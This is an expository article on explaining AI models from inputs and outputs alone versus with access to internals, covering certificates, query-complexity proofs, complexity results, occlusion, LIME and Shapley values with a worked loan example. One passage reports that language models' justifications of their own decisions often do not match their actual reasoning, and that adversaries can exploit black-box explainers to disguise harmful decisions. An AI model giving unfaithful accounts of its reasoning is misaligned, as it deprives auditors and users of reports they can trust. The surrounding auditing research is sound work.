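# Explaining AI models from inputs and outputs alone: search cost, heuristics and the comparison with access to internals

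## Kinds of access to a model and kinds of explanation

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives a particular output or how it behaves in general. Most current models are neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell from a list of them why the network refused a loan or labelled a sheep as a cow. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining trained models. Some only send inputs to the model and record its outputs, while others read the numbers inside it. Many people who want an explanation, such as a refused applicant or an outside auditor, cannot look inside the model, so it matters how much an explainer (the person or program that produces the explanation) loses by working from inputs and outputs alone.

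### Levels of access

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the input. The gradient lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. A program computes it by working backwards through the network after a forward pass, which requires the weights and the activations. Someone who can see only inputs and outputs can only estimate the gradient, by changing inputs slightly and comparing the outputs.

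Black-box access allows someone only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A query is one input together with its output. White-box access gives full access to the model's weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes in white-box access the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Grey-box access is black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word.

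Papers define grey-box access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) moves fine-tuning from white-box to grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that runs somebody else's model and has the logs and system prompts but no access to internals. Access to probabilities is also hard to classify. Image classifiers often return a probability with the label, which makes it part of the output, and *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) calls its method black-box although the method needs that probability.

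Black-box access, as defined here, lets the explainer choose the inputs. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) mention a harder variant in which the explainer has only a fixed set of past decisions. They set it aside because they found too little work on it.

Outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. That may be changing. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter that set conditions in response.

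### Kinds of explanation

A small invented model makes the kinds of explanation easier to compare. A lender's model reads 10 yes/no fields from an application. It approves if the applicant has a guarantor (g), or if income is high (a) and there is no past default (b). In logical notation, with 1 for "yes" and for "approve", the model is

f = g ∨ (a ∧ b).

The other seven fields don't affect the model's decision. The applicant has g, a and b, and the model approves the application. Ten yes/no fields allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications, and the model approves 640 of them.

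**Feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Many methods also require the contributions to sum to f(x) − f(r), where x is the input and r is a reference input that carries no information (Camburu, 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*). The reference input replaces each feature with a value that stands for its absence, such as black for a pixel. If "no" is the replacement value for every field of the loan application, f(x) is 1 and f(r) is 0, so the ten contributions must sum to 1. Many sets of numbers meet this requirement. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives one such set by switching the fields from "no" to "yes" in every possible order and averaging the effect of each switch. Switching g produces approval in four of the six orders of g, a and b, while switching a and switching b each produce it in one.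 The attribution is therefore 2/3 for g, 1/6 each for a and b, and 0 for the rest.

**A certificate** is a set of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) writes the condition as f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on the set. Our applicant has two certificates with no unnecessary features, {g} and {a, b}. High income alone is not a certificate, because an applicant with high income, a past default and no guarantor is refused. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) notes that certificates are also called "sufficient reasons" and "anchors" in machine learning. The condition for an anchor is usually looser, however. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, requires only high precision, meaning that the output stays the same for most inputs that meet the stated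 conditions. Precision depends on how one samples those inputs. If every application is equally likely, the condition "income is high" has a precision of 75 per cent, because half of the applicants who meet it have a guarantor and half of the rest have no past default.

**A counterfactual** is a small change to the input that alters the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues proposed such statements partly because producing one doesn't require disclosing how the model works. A single decision can have several counterfactuals, and the closest may not be the most useful, for instance if it involves something the person cannot change. In the lender example, no single change turns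 the approval into a refusal, but losing g and either a or b does.

**A rule that predicts behaviour on new inputs** covers more than one decision. Here the complete rule is the formula itself. A simpler rule, "approve if there is a guarantor", agrees with the model on 896 of the 1,024 applications, or 87.5 per cent. Guidotti and colleagues call this agreement fidelity and use it to score surrogate models, which are simple models that an explainer fits to the queries and reads in place of the original. An explainer can easily arrive at the simpler rule, because ten random queries miss all 128 exceptions about 26 per cent of the time and then provide no evidence against it.

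Prediction can also measure other explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A second model predicts the first model's answers to altered questions with and without the explanation, and the score is the difference in accuracy. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make yes/no decisions from 10 named fields by a hidden rule, a setup close to the lender example. The explainer sees 10 queries, writes down a rule, and is scored on 90 further inputs.

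These kinds of explanation can disagree about the same decision and all be correct, because they answer different questions. Camburu illustrates this with an invented model that rates film reviews. The model looks for "very good", "nice" and "good", in that order, and returns 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, or 0 if it finds none. It rates the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" 0.7. The smallest set of words that suffices for this rating is "nice" alone. Shapley values give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because the rating would still have been 0.6 without "nice". Anyone comparing black-box and white-box methods has to use the same kind of explanation for both, or they may mistake a difference in the question for an error.

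### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determines the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring faithfulness, they argue, because people who could judge the match would already understand the model. They found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and they argue for measuring it by degree rather than as yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere.

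They also point out that much of this work assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this is true. Suppose that two lenders' programs always give the same outputs, but one checks for a guarantor and then for income and defaults, while the other looks up each application in a table of 1,024 rows. If the assumption holds, a faithful method must explain both programs identically, and access to internals could reduce the number of queries needed but could never correct an explanation that already takes every output into account. If the assumption fails, the internals contain information about how each program reasons that no number of queries will reveal.

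A certificate is faithful if the set fixes the output, and unfaithful otherwise. Attributions are harder to check. The usual tool is the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced as the deletion metric. The tester ranks the pixels of an image by claimed importance, removes them in that order, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A steep fall, which gives a small area under the curve, counts in favour of the attribution. Their companion test, insertion, adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a fast rise counts in the attribution's favour. Because both tests need only queries, they can score black-box and white-box methods alike, but describing the mechanism correctly does not in itself improve a method's score.

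On the loan application, with "no" as the replacement value, the ranking g, a, b produces a refusal after two deletions and the ranking a, b, g after three, so the test separates these two rankings as intended. But the ranking a, g, b also needs two deletions, so the test cannot show that g matters more than a. With "yes" as the replacement value, the decision never changes, because the applicant already has "yes" in every field that affects it, and all rankings get the same score.

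Because of this dependence on the replacement value, a deletion score means little unless its author states the value used. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. The ranking of the methods changed when they replaced the deleted pixels with noise, a constant, shuffled patches or other substitutes. They also proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, which merely adds up weighted inputs. One group of methods is optimal if deletion means setting a feature to zero, and a different group is optimal if it means adding random noise. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80 per cent of its score came from images far from anything in the ordinary data, where the classifier's behaviour is a poor guide.

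### The argument for access to internals

The case against relying on black-box explanation has four premises.

1. The possible inputs are too many to try.
2. A black-box explainer must therefore choose inputs by heuristics, that is, by rules that limit what it tries without a guarantee of keeping the right explanation.
3. Those heuristics can distort the explanation.
4. Internals supply information that reduces the need for them.

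The first two premises come from Casper and colleagues, who write about outside audits of AI systems. They say that the number of possible inputs makes it intractable to understand a system completely from queries, so evaluators must use heuristics to find relevant inputs. This point is about evaluation in general, including the search for failures. On explanation in particular, they call black-box methods "often unreliable". Many counterfactual methods fail to identify reliably which features cause the output, and an adversary can exploit black-box explanation methods to make a harmful decision look harmless. Language models that justify their own decisions also tend not to describe their actual reasoning. Casper and colleagues observe that the choice of inputs biases the results of an evaluation, which supports premise 3. They argue for premise 4 by pointing to gradient-based methods and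 to the study of a model's internal mechanisms, though they grant that the tools for studying those mechanisms are imperfect.

They support all this by citing other researchers' work and run no experiment. They do not say how many queries an explanation takes, how large the distortion is, or how much of it access to internals would remove. Without such figures, the argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which varies enormously with the model. The lender's model has 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, and premise 1 is false for that model. With 60 yes/no fields there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take more than 36,000 years.

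The step from premise 1 to premise 2 also needs support. An explainer that cannot try every input may still find an exact explanation with a modest number of well-chosen queries, if the model has structure it can exploit. Blanc and colleagues prove how many queries a certificate requires under different assumptions about the model. They also note that the best-known method for finding anchors relies on heuristics without provable guarantees, so premise 2 describes common practice, whatever is possible in principle.

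Premise 3 is only that distortion can happen, so one clear case is enough to establish it. Finding out how often it happens, and how badly, takes experiments on the shortcuts that explainers actually take: the replacement values they choose, the samples they draw and the explanations they never consider. Testing premise 4 requires direct comparison. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the same deletion test on black-box and white-box attributions for image classifiers. Zhong and colleagues gave every method the same 10 queries and added the output of one white-box tool at a time, which separates what the internals contribute from what the queries already contained. Camburu writes more generally that black-box explainers work on any model and are quicker to apply, but risk picking up correlations between inputs and outputs that do not reflect how the model works.

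## How many queries an exact explanation needs

A certificate is either right or wrong, which makes it possible to prove how many queries an explainer needs to find one. The proofs concern a model f with n yes/no features and a yes/no output. For an input x, let C(f, x) be the size of its smallest certificate. The certificate complexity of the model is the largest of these sizes over all inputs:

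C(f) = max C(f, x) over all x.

The letter k stands for this number or an upper limit on it. Blanc and colleagues require the explainer to find a certificate of at most k features for a given input.

The lender's model has n = 10 and k = 2. Certifying an approval takes one field if the applicant has a guarantor and two otherwise. Certifying a refusal takes two fields, because the certificate must fix g at "no" and either a or b at "no". Our applicant has two certificates, {g} and {a, b}. Both are within the limit of two fields, so either is a correct answer to the task, even though {g} is half the size of {a, b}.

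### Monotone models

A model is monotone if turning a feature from "no" to "yes" never lowers the output. The lender's model is monotone, because b records the absence of a default and a "yes" never hurts the applicant. An image classifier generally isn't, since brightening a pixel may raise a label's score in one picture and lower it in another.

Dana Angluin's 1988 local search finds certificates for monotone models. For an approval, it starts with all the fields in which the applicant has "yes". This set is a certificate because the other fields can only change to "yes", which cannot reverse an approval in a monotone model. The search then tests each field in turn by querying an application with "yes" in the rest of the current set and "no" everywhere else. It drops the field from the set if the model still approves, and keeps it otherwise. No field needs a second test, because monotonicity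 ensures that a field needed for approval is still needed after others are dropped. The search takes at most about n queries.

Suppose the search tests g first. The model approves the application with a and b alone, so the search drops g. The model then refuses if either a or b is removed, so the search keeps both and returns {a, b}. If the search tests a first, the model approves with g and b, so the search drops a. Approval now depends on g, so the search keeps g, drops b and returns {g}. Starting with b gives the same result. Of the six possible orders of g, a and b, two lead to {a, b} and four to {g}. The seven irrelevant fields are dropped wherever they come in the order. The order therefore determines whether the applicant is told about her guarantor or about her income and repayment record, even though nothing in the model favours one order over another.

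The final set never has more than k fields, because every application has a certificate of at most k fields, and for one application every certificate must contain the whole set. That application has "yes" in the set's fields and "no" everywhere else, and turning off any field in the set changes the output.

Blanc and colleagues proved that no local search can do much better than n queries. They call a search local if its first query is the input itself and every later query differs in one feature from an earlier one. Suppose a model copies one hidden field out of a million, and the applicant has "yes" in every field. After 1,000 queries, a local search has changed at most 999 different fields to "no", and its chance of naming the right one is at most 0.1 per cent. A search that may change many fields at once needs only 20 queries, because it can change half of the remaining candidates to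 "no" each time.

The paper's own method makes such jumps. It takes at most a constant multiple of k⁸ log n queries, written O(k⁸ log n), and has three steps.

1. **Find a certificate for some input, whichever it is.** The method draws random inputs in which each field is "yes" with probability p, and looks for the critical value of p at which the model approves half of them. It then estimates each field's influence, which is how often a change in that field alone changes the output for such inputs. It fixes the most influential field, at "yes" if the critical value is below one half and at "no" otherwise. Each fix pushes the critical value towards 0 or 1 by an amount on the order of 1/k³ or more. After O(k³) fixes the output is constant, and the fixed fields are a certificate for some input.
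2. **Adapt it to the applicant.** The method now sets those fields to the applicant's own values and repeats the first step on what remains, until the output is constant. O(k) repetitions are enough, because every certificate for an approval shares a field with every certificate for a refusal. Otherwise one application could satisfy both. Each repetition therefore shortens the remaining certificates for one of the two outputs by at least one field.
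3. **Trim the result.** The certificate now has O(k⁴) fields. Angluin's search cuts it to k or fewer, and the number of queries for this step depends on k alone.

For the lender, the chance of approval at probability p is p + p² − p³, which reaches one half at about p = 0.40. At that value, changing g alters the output 84 per cent of the time, and changing a or b alone alters it 24 per cent of the time. The method fixes g at "yes". The model then approves every remaining application, so the method returns {g} after one round.

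The factor k⁸ makes this a theoretical result. With k = 10, and ignoring constants, the method needs fewer queries than Angluin's only if the model has more than about three billion features. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) replaces this method with a much simpler one. The algorithm lines up the applicant's "yes" fields in any order and finds the smallest number of them, counted from the front, that secures approval when every other field is "no". Because the model is monotone, a binary search finds this number in about log₂ n queries. This front group would not secure approval without its last field, so the algorithm adds that field to the certificate and drops the fields behind it. It then repeats the search among the fields in front, holding the chosen field at "yes", and stops when the chosen fields are enough on their own. In the order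 a, b, g, the first two fields are enough, so the algorithm adds b and then a. If g comes first, the certificate is {g}.

This takes at most k(log₂ n + 1) queries, or about 63 for a million features and k = 3. A lower bound that Blanc and colleagues had already proved leaves little room for improvement. Each query returns a yes or no, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q cases. A million features contain about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three, and each of these sets is the only certificate of that size for some model. Telling them apart takes at least 58 queries. A monotone model with a million features has 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, but an exact explanation of one decision can still take only a few dozen queries, so a large number of inputs does not by itself force an explainer to use heuristics.

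Finding the shortest certificate for a particular input, however, can take far more queries. Gupta and Manoj describe a family of monotone models that shows this. One such model has 60 fields. It approves every application with more than 30 fields at "yes" and refuses every application with fewer than 30. Among applications with exactly 30, it approves only one secret combination. For an applicant with "yes" in all 60 fields, any 31 fields are a certificate, and their method returns one of at most that size in about 220 queries. The only 30-field certificate consists of the fields at "yes" in the secret combination, and each query can test just one of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ candidates. To have a better than even chance of finding it, an explainer must try more than half of them, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ queries.

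### A hidden pattern

Without monotonicity, even a very short certificate can take many queries to find. Suppose a model has 100,000 yes/no fields and approves only applications that match a secret pattern, which requires "yes" in some fields and "no" in others, 20 in total. The model refuses our applicant, and the explainer wants to know why. Any single pattern field in which the applicant has the wrong value is a certificate, and so a complete answer, because the model refuses everyone with that value.

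Until the first approval, every query returns "refuse", so the explainer could choose all its queries in advance without losing anything. Each query matches the secret pattern with probability 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, so the chance that q queries include an approval is at most q/2²⁰. If none is approved, the explainer has to guess, and a guess of 20 fields has at most a 20 × 20/100,000, or 0.4 per cent, chance of containing any of the pattern's fields. Ten thousand queries therefore give a total chance of success below 1.4 per cent. An even chance takes more than half a million queries, and an explainer who tries random applications needs about a million on average to see one approval.

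Blanc and colleagues prove this for any k. Combined with the earlier counting argument, their result shows that an arbitrary model can require on the order of 2^k + k log n queries. In the example, nearly all of the queries go to finding the first approved application. Once the explainer has one, it can redefine "yes" for each field as "has the same value as in this application". This makes the model monotone, and Gupta and Manoj's method then finds all 20 fields in at most about 360 queries.

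Being able to choose the queries also matters. Blanc and colleagues show that even for a monotone model, an explainer who receives only random examples needs on the order of 2^k of them, because a random application seldom meets k conditions at once. Someone who has only a file of past decisions is in a similar position.

It is therefore useful to know that a model is monotone, but queries can't establish this. A model may follow a monotone rule except on inputs that match a secret pattern of 20 fields, and it will look monotone until somebody queries a matching input. Anyone using the methods that need few queries has to confirm monotonicity with the developer or by inspecting the model's internals.

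When k is small, even an arbitrary model can be explained with few queries. Blanc and colleagues give a method whose number of queries is exponential in k but grows only with log n. It collects random queries, lists every set of k features, and eliminates each set that a query contradicts. Query complexity does not count the computation needed to list and check these sets, which number about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for 100,000 features and k = 3.

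### Approximate certificates

An explainer can avoid the worst case by accepting a certificate that sometimes fails. For a chosen distribution of inputs, a set S is an ε-error certificate for x if

Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y agrees with x on S] ≤ ε.

This is the anchor condition again, with a precision of 1 − ε. For the hidden pattern, the empty set now qualifies as an explanation of the refusal, because the model refuses all but about one in a million random applications. If 299 random queries all return "refuse", the explainer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the error is below 1 per cent. The explainer no longer needs to search for the pattern, but only because the definition no longer requires the explanation to account for rare approvals. The applicant learns that the model refuses nearly everyone, but learns nothing about how to get a loan.

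Some approximate methods have proven guarantees. One, published by Blanc, Lange and Tan in 2021, works on any model, monotone or not, with a number of queries polynomial in k, 1/ε and n. It estimates which feature has the most influence, fixes that feature at the input's value and repeats. In a later paper, Blanc and colleagues explain that the certificate may have an error of up to ε and may be larger than k, and that the method may fail altogether for a small share of inputs. Both the error and the share of failures are calculated on the assumption that every input is equally likely, which they call the main limitation.

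In the lender example, the precision of 75 per cent for "income is high" depends on the assumption that all applications are equally likely. If 5 per cent of real applicants have a guarantor and 60 per cent have no past default, independently of each other and of income, the precision falls to 62 per cent. If 90 per cent instead have no past default, it rises to about 90 per cent.

### What remains hard with the weights in hand

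An explainer who has the weights can compute the output for any input, so they have enough information to establish any true statement about the model's outputs. In some cases the answer is also easy to read off. Suppose the hidden-pattern model is a decision tree, a chart of yes/no tests in which each answer leads to the next test or to a verdict. If the tree tests the 20 fields in turn, one path ends in approval, and anyone who can see the tree can copy the pattern from it in 20 steps, while someone with only queries needs about a million queries to find it.

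In general, deriving the answer from the weights can take an enormous amount of computing. Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the computing time grows with input size. They count a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though this is unproved.

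The class Σ₂ᵖ lies one level above NP. Its problems have the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a condition holds?" The search for a small certificate has this form: is there a set of at most k features such that, for every way of filling in the others, the output stays the same? Researchers believe that some problems in Σ₂ᵖ would remain intractable even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

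Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, analysed how hard this search is for three kinds of model when the explainer knows everything about them. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. Its smallest certificate is easy to find by ranking the features by how much each supports the decision, then keeping the top ones until the rest cannot reverse it. For a decision tree, a proposed certificate is easy to check by following the branches compatible with it, but finding the smallest is NP-hard. For a neural network, finding the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and even checking a proposed certificate is coNP-complete, which means that one counterexample refutes it quickly but no comparably quick way to confirm it is known.

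The reason is that a network can imitate any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and a unit that adds m inputs, subtracts m − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0 acts as AND. If a formula is false for some input, the corresponding network outputs 0 on that input, and the empty set is a certificate for that output if and only if no input makes the formula true. Deciding whether some input makes a formula true is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. As with the hidden pattern, the explainer is looking for a rare input that changes the output. The weights determine whether one exists, but working this out from them may take as long as trying the inputs.

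*Certification with an NP Oracle* shows how much easier finding certificates becomes with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step. Without monotonicity, dropping features one by one can end at a certificate whose size is proportional to n and from which no feature can be removed, even though every input has a certificate of about log n features. With the oracle, a randomised method finds one of O(k⁵) features by drawing approved and refused inputs in equal numbers and measuring each feature's influence on this balanced mixture. An explainer with only queries cannot do this for the hidden pattern, because they have no approved inputs to draw. Even with the oracle, finding the shortest certificate for a given input remains intractable, since coming within a factor of n^0.99 of the shortest length is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

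All of these results concern the worst case, a limitation that Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. If the complexity classes differ as researchers believe, the results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but not one that works for most networks people use. Programs for solving satisfiability problems often succeed on large practical instances, and *Certification with an NP Oracle* gives this as a reason to study what an explainer could do with such programs.

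Even for an approximate explanation, computing the precision of a condition exactly means counting the inputs on which the output stays the same, which Barceló and colleagues show is intractable for networks and even for perceptrons. Estimating this is easy, though, and doesn't require access to internals. For any model, fewer than 1,000 random queries that meet the condition are enough to estimate the precision to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. An explainer with access to the weights would normally run the model on random inputs too.

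Finding a good approximate certificate is harder than measuring one. Suppose a model refuses only applicants who have had a loan and not repaid it, and the applicant in question has repaid a past loan. If all combinations are equally likely, the model approves 75 per cent of applications, but only 50 per cent of those with a past loan. Adding the fact that this applicant has had a loan therefore makes the explanation less precise. This can't happen with exact certificates, because once a set fixes the output, every larger set containing it does too. One-by-one deletion depends on that property. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites earlier work showing that finding an approximate certificate with no smaller one inside it is NP-hard even for decision trees. For exact certificates, the same task takes polynomial time.

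Restricting explanations to realistic inputs has a similar effect. An exact certificate must hold for every possible input, so the explainer may prefer one that must hold only for realistic inputs. That requires a second model to tell realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) use the example of a decision tree that labels small images as "0" or "1". A certificate with no superfluous pixels takes polynomial time to find if it must hold for all images, but if it must hold only for images of those two digits, the explainer needs a detector for them, which may have to be a large neural network, and the task becomes NP-hard. They prove that the difficulty of explaining the detector dominates the difficulty of the whole task.

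### Models that become easy when their structure is visible

Because the general results are discouraging, recent work has looked for kinds of model that an explainer with full access can handle. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study decision trees, lists and sets of if-then rules, and groups of such models that vote. Most of the explanation problems they consider are NP-hard in general, but some become manageable when a particular quantity is small, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules. The computing time is then some function of the small quantity multiplied by a fixed power of the model's size. With 1,000 features and an explanation of five features, a method of this kind that takes 2⁵ × 1,000 steps needs 32,000, while one that takes 1,000⁵ steps needs 10¹⁵. They trace many of the hard cases to whether the model gives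 the same output for every input, the same question the explainer could not settle by querying the hidden-pattern model.

Models that look simple can be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles, in which several models vote. An ensemble of a few decision trees stays manageable for several kinds of explanation. Three trees with 100 end points each have at most a million combinations of end points, and a computer can go through them all. The smallest certificate is still NP-hard to find, as it is for a single tree. A single linear model is easy to explain, but an ensemble of two is already intractable for every kind of explanation in the study. Two linear models that must both approve can encode the condition that a selection of numbers adds up to an exact total, and deciding whether such a selection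 exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Ensembles of many models remain hard to explain even when each model has constant size.

Additive models are the clearest example of how a model's structure can make exact explanations easier to find. They compute a separate number from each feature and add these numbers up. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that the smallest certificate takes polynomial time to find when each feature has only a few possible values, even if a neural network computes each number. The explainer tries every value of each feature separately, records how far each feature can lower the total, and keeps those that can lower it most. When features take very many values or vary continuously, this works only if the separate functions are simple, such as smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. If they are neural networks or groups of boosted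 trees, the problem becomes hard again.

An explainer doesn't need the weights if it knows that the model is additive and each field has few possible values. Suppose that a lender's additive model has 60 fields with five possible values each, and that it returns its score and the cut-off for approval. With one query for the applicant and four for each field, 241 in total, the explainer can measure how much every value of every field changes the score. It can then compute the smallest certificate exactly, although there are about 10⁴² possible applications.

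Changing the question can also make the problem tractable. *Unifying Formal Explanations* considers sets of features that preserve a model's output on average over a whole dataset, instead of for one applicant. Adding a feature to such a set never lowers the average, so deleting features one by one works again and finds a set with no superfluous features in polynomial time for any model. The calculation needs only the model's outputs on the dataset, so query access is enough. However, the explanation covers only inputs like those in the dataset, and it may describe an individual decision badly.

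These results support only part of premise 4, that internals supply information which reduces the need for heuristics. Internals can replace an exponential number of queries, as in the decision tree with the hidden pattern. An explainer who has them can also still run the model, so having them is never a disadvantage in principle. But for monotone models, and for additive models with few values per feature, a reliable description of the structure is enough to make exact explanation by queries feasible. A developer could give outsiders that description while keeping the weights private.

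Neural networks usually have no such simple structure. Access to the weights removes the shortage of information, but finding the smallest certificate for a large network still generally requires heuristics, as it does with queries alone. The advantage of white-box access then depends on whether quantities that are quick to compute from the internals, such as gradients, guide those heuristics better than queries that take the same effort, and complexity theory doesn't settle that.

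## Estimating feature importance from a limited number of queries

A certificate must hold for every input it covers, and confirming that can take an impractical number of queries. Feature attributions are easier to approximate because each one is a difference or an average. An explainer can estimate it from a sample of inputs and use more queries to make the estimate more precise.

Black-box attribution methods set some features to a replacement value, query the model and compare outputs. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their values and all others take the replacement value. In the lender example, f = g ∨ (a ∧ b), and the replacement value is "no". Then v({a, b}) is 1 because high income and no past default are enough for approval, while v({a}) is 0. The methods differ in which sets they query and how they combine the results.

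### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion replaces each feature in turn and records how far the output falls. If N is the set of all features, the attribution for feature i is v(N) − v(N without i). This takes n + 1 queries for n features, or 11 for the loan application.

For our applicant, every one of these differences is zero, because no single change turns her approval into a refusal. The zeros are correct, but reading them as measures of importance would lead to the false conclusion that the decision depended on none of the fields. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in pictures of faces. Covering one eye or the mouth may barely lower a classifier's score, while covering both lowers it a great deal.

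### Fitting a linear model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which removes many features at once and fits a linear surrogate model to the results.

1. Divide the input into features that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make copies of the input with a random selection of features removed. The number removed is also random.
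3. Query the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the attributions.

The fit looks for the linear model h that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − h(z)]² + Ω(h), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the copies z. D is the distance from the original input x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty that rules out any model with more than K features. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients.

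The easiest version to work out by hand uses all 1,024 loan applications with equal weights and no limit on the number of features. Each coefficient is then the average output with the field at "yes" minus the average with it at "no". The model approves every application with a guarantor and a quarter of those without, so the coefficient of g is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. It approves three quarters of applications with high income and half of those without, so the coefficient of a is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The coefficient of b is also 1/4, and those of the other seven fields are zero.

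If copies are weighted by distance, so that each removed field divides a copy's weight by nine, the coefficients fall to 0.19 for g and 0.09 each for a and b. As the weights concentrate around the original application, all three coefficients approach zero, which is the occlusion result. The choice of σ can therefore make the guarantor look decisive or irrelevant for the same model and applicant.

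### Shapley values

The unweighted coefficients add up to 5/4, yet the applicant's fields together raise the output only from 0 to 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out three conditions that rule out such results. The attributions must add up to the total change in the output. A feature that is already absent must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature's effect is at least as large as before in every combination with other features, its attribution must not fall. Once the explainer has decided how to represent absence, only the Shapley values meet all three:

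φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what adding i then changes.

Applied to g, a and b, the only fields that matter, the formula gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same values as counting the orders. Adding g changes the output when S is empty, {a} or {b}, which have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Adding a changes it only when S is {b}, and adding b only when S is {a}, each with a weight of 1/6.

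Occlusion, the unweighted fit and the Shapley value all use the differences v(S with i) − v(S), but weight them differently. Occlusion uses only the largest set S. The unweighted fit weights every set equally, and adding g changes the output for three of the four. The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. Adding g changes the output for every set of size zero or one but not for the set of size two, so g's Shapley value is 2/3.

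Lundberg and Lee also showed that a linear regression can produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives an input with k of its n features present the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k features. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the fit to match the output exactly with all features absent and with all present. With 10 fields, an input that keeps one field or nine weighs 70 times as much as one that keeps five. LIME's weights, in contrast, favour only inputs close to the original. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choice of weights heuristic and point out that it does not produce Shapley values. Every query in KernelSHAP contributes to the estimates for all features at once, so it needs fewer queries than sampling each feature's value separately.

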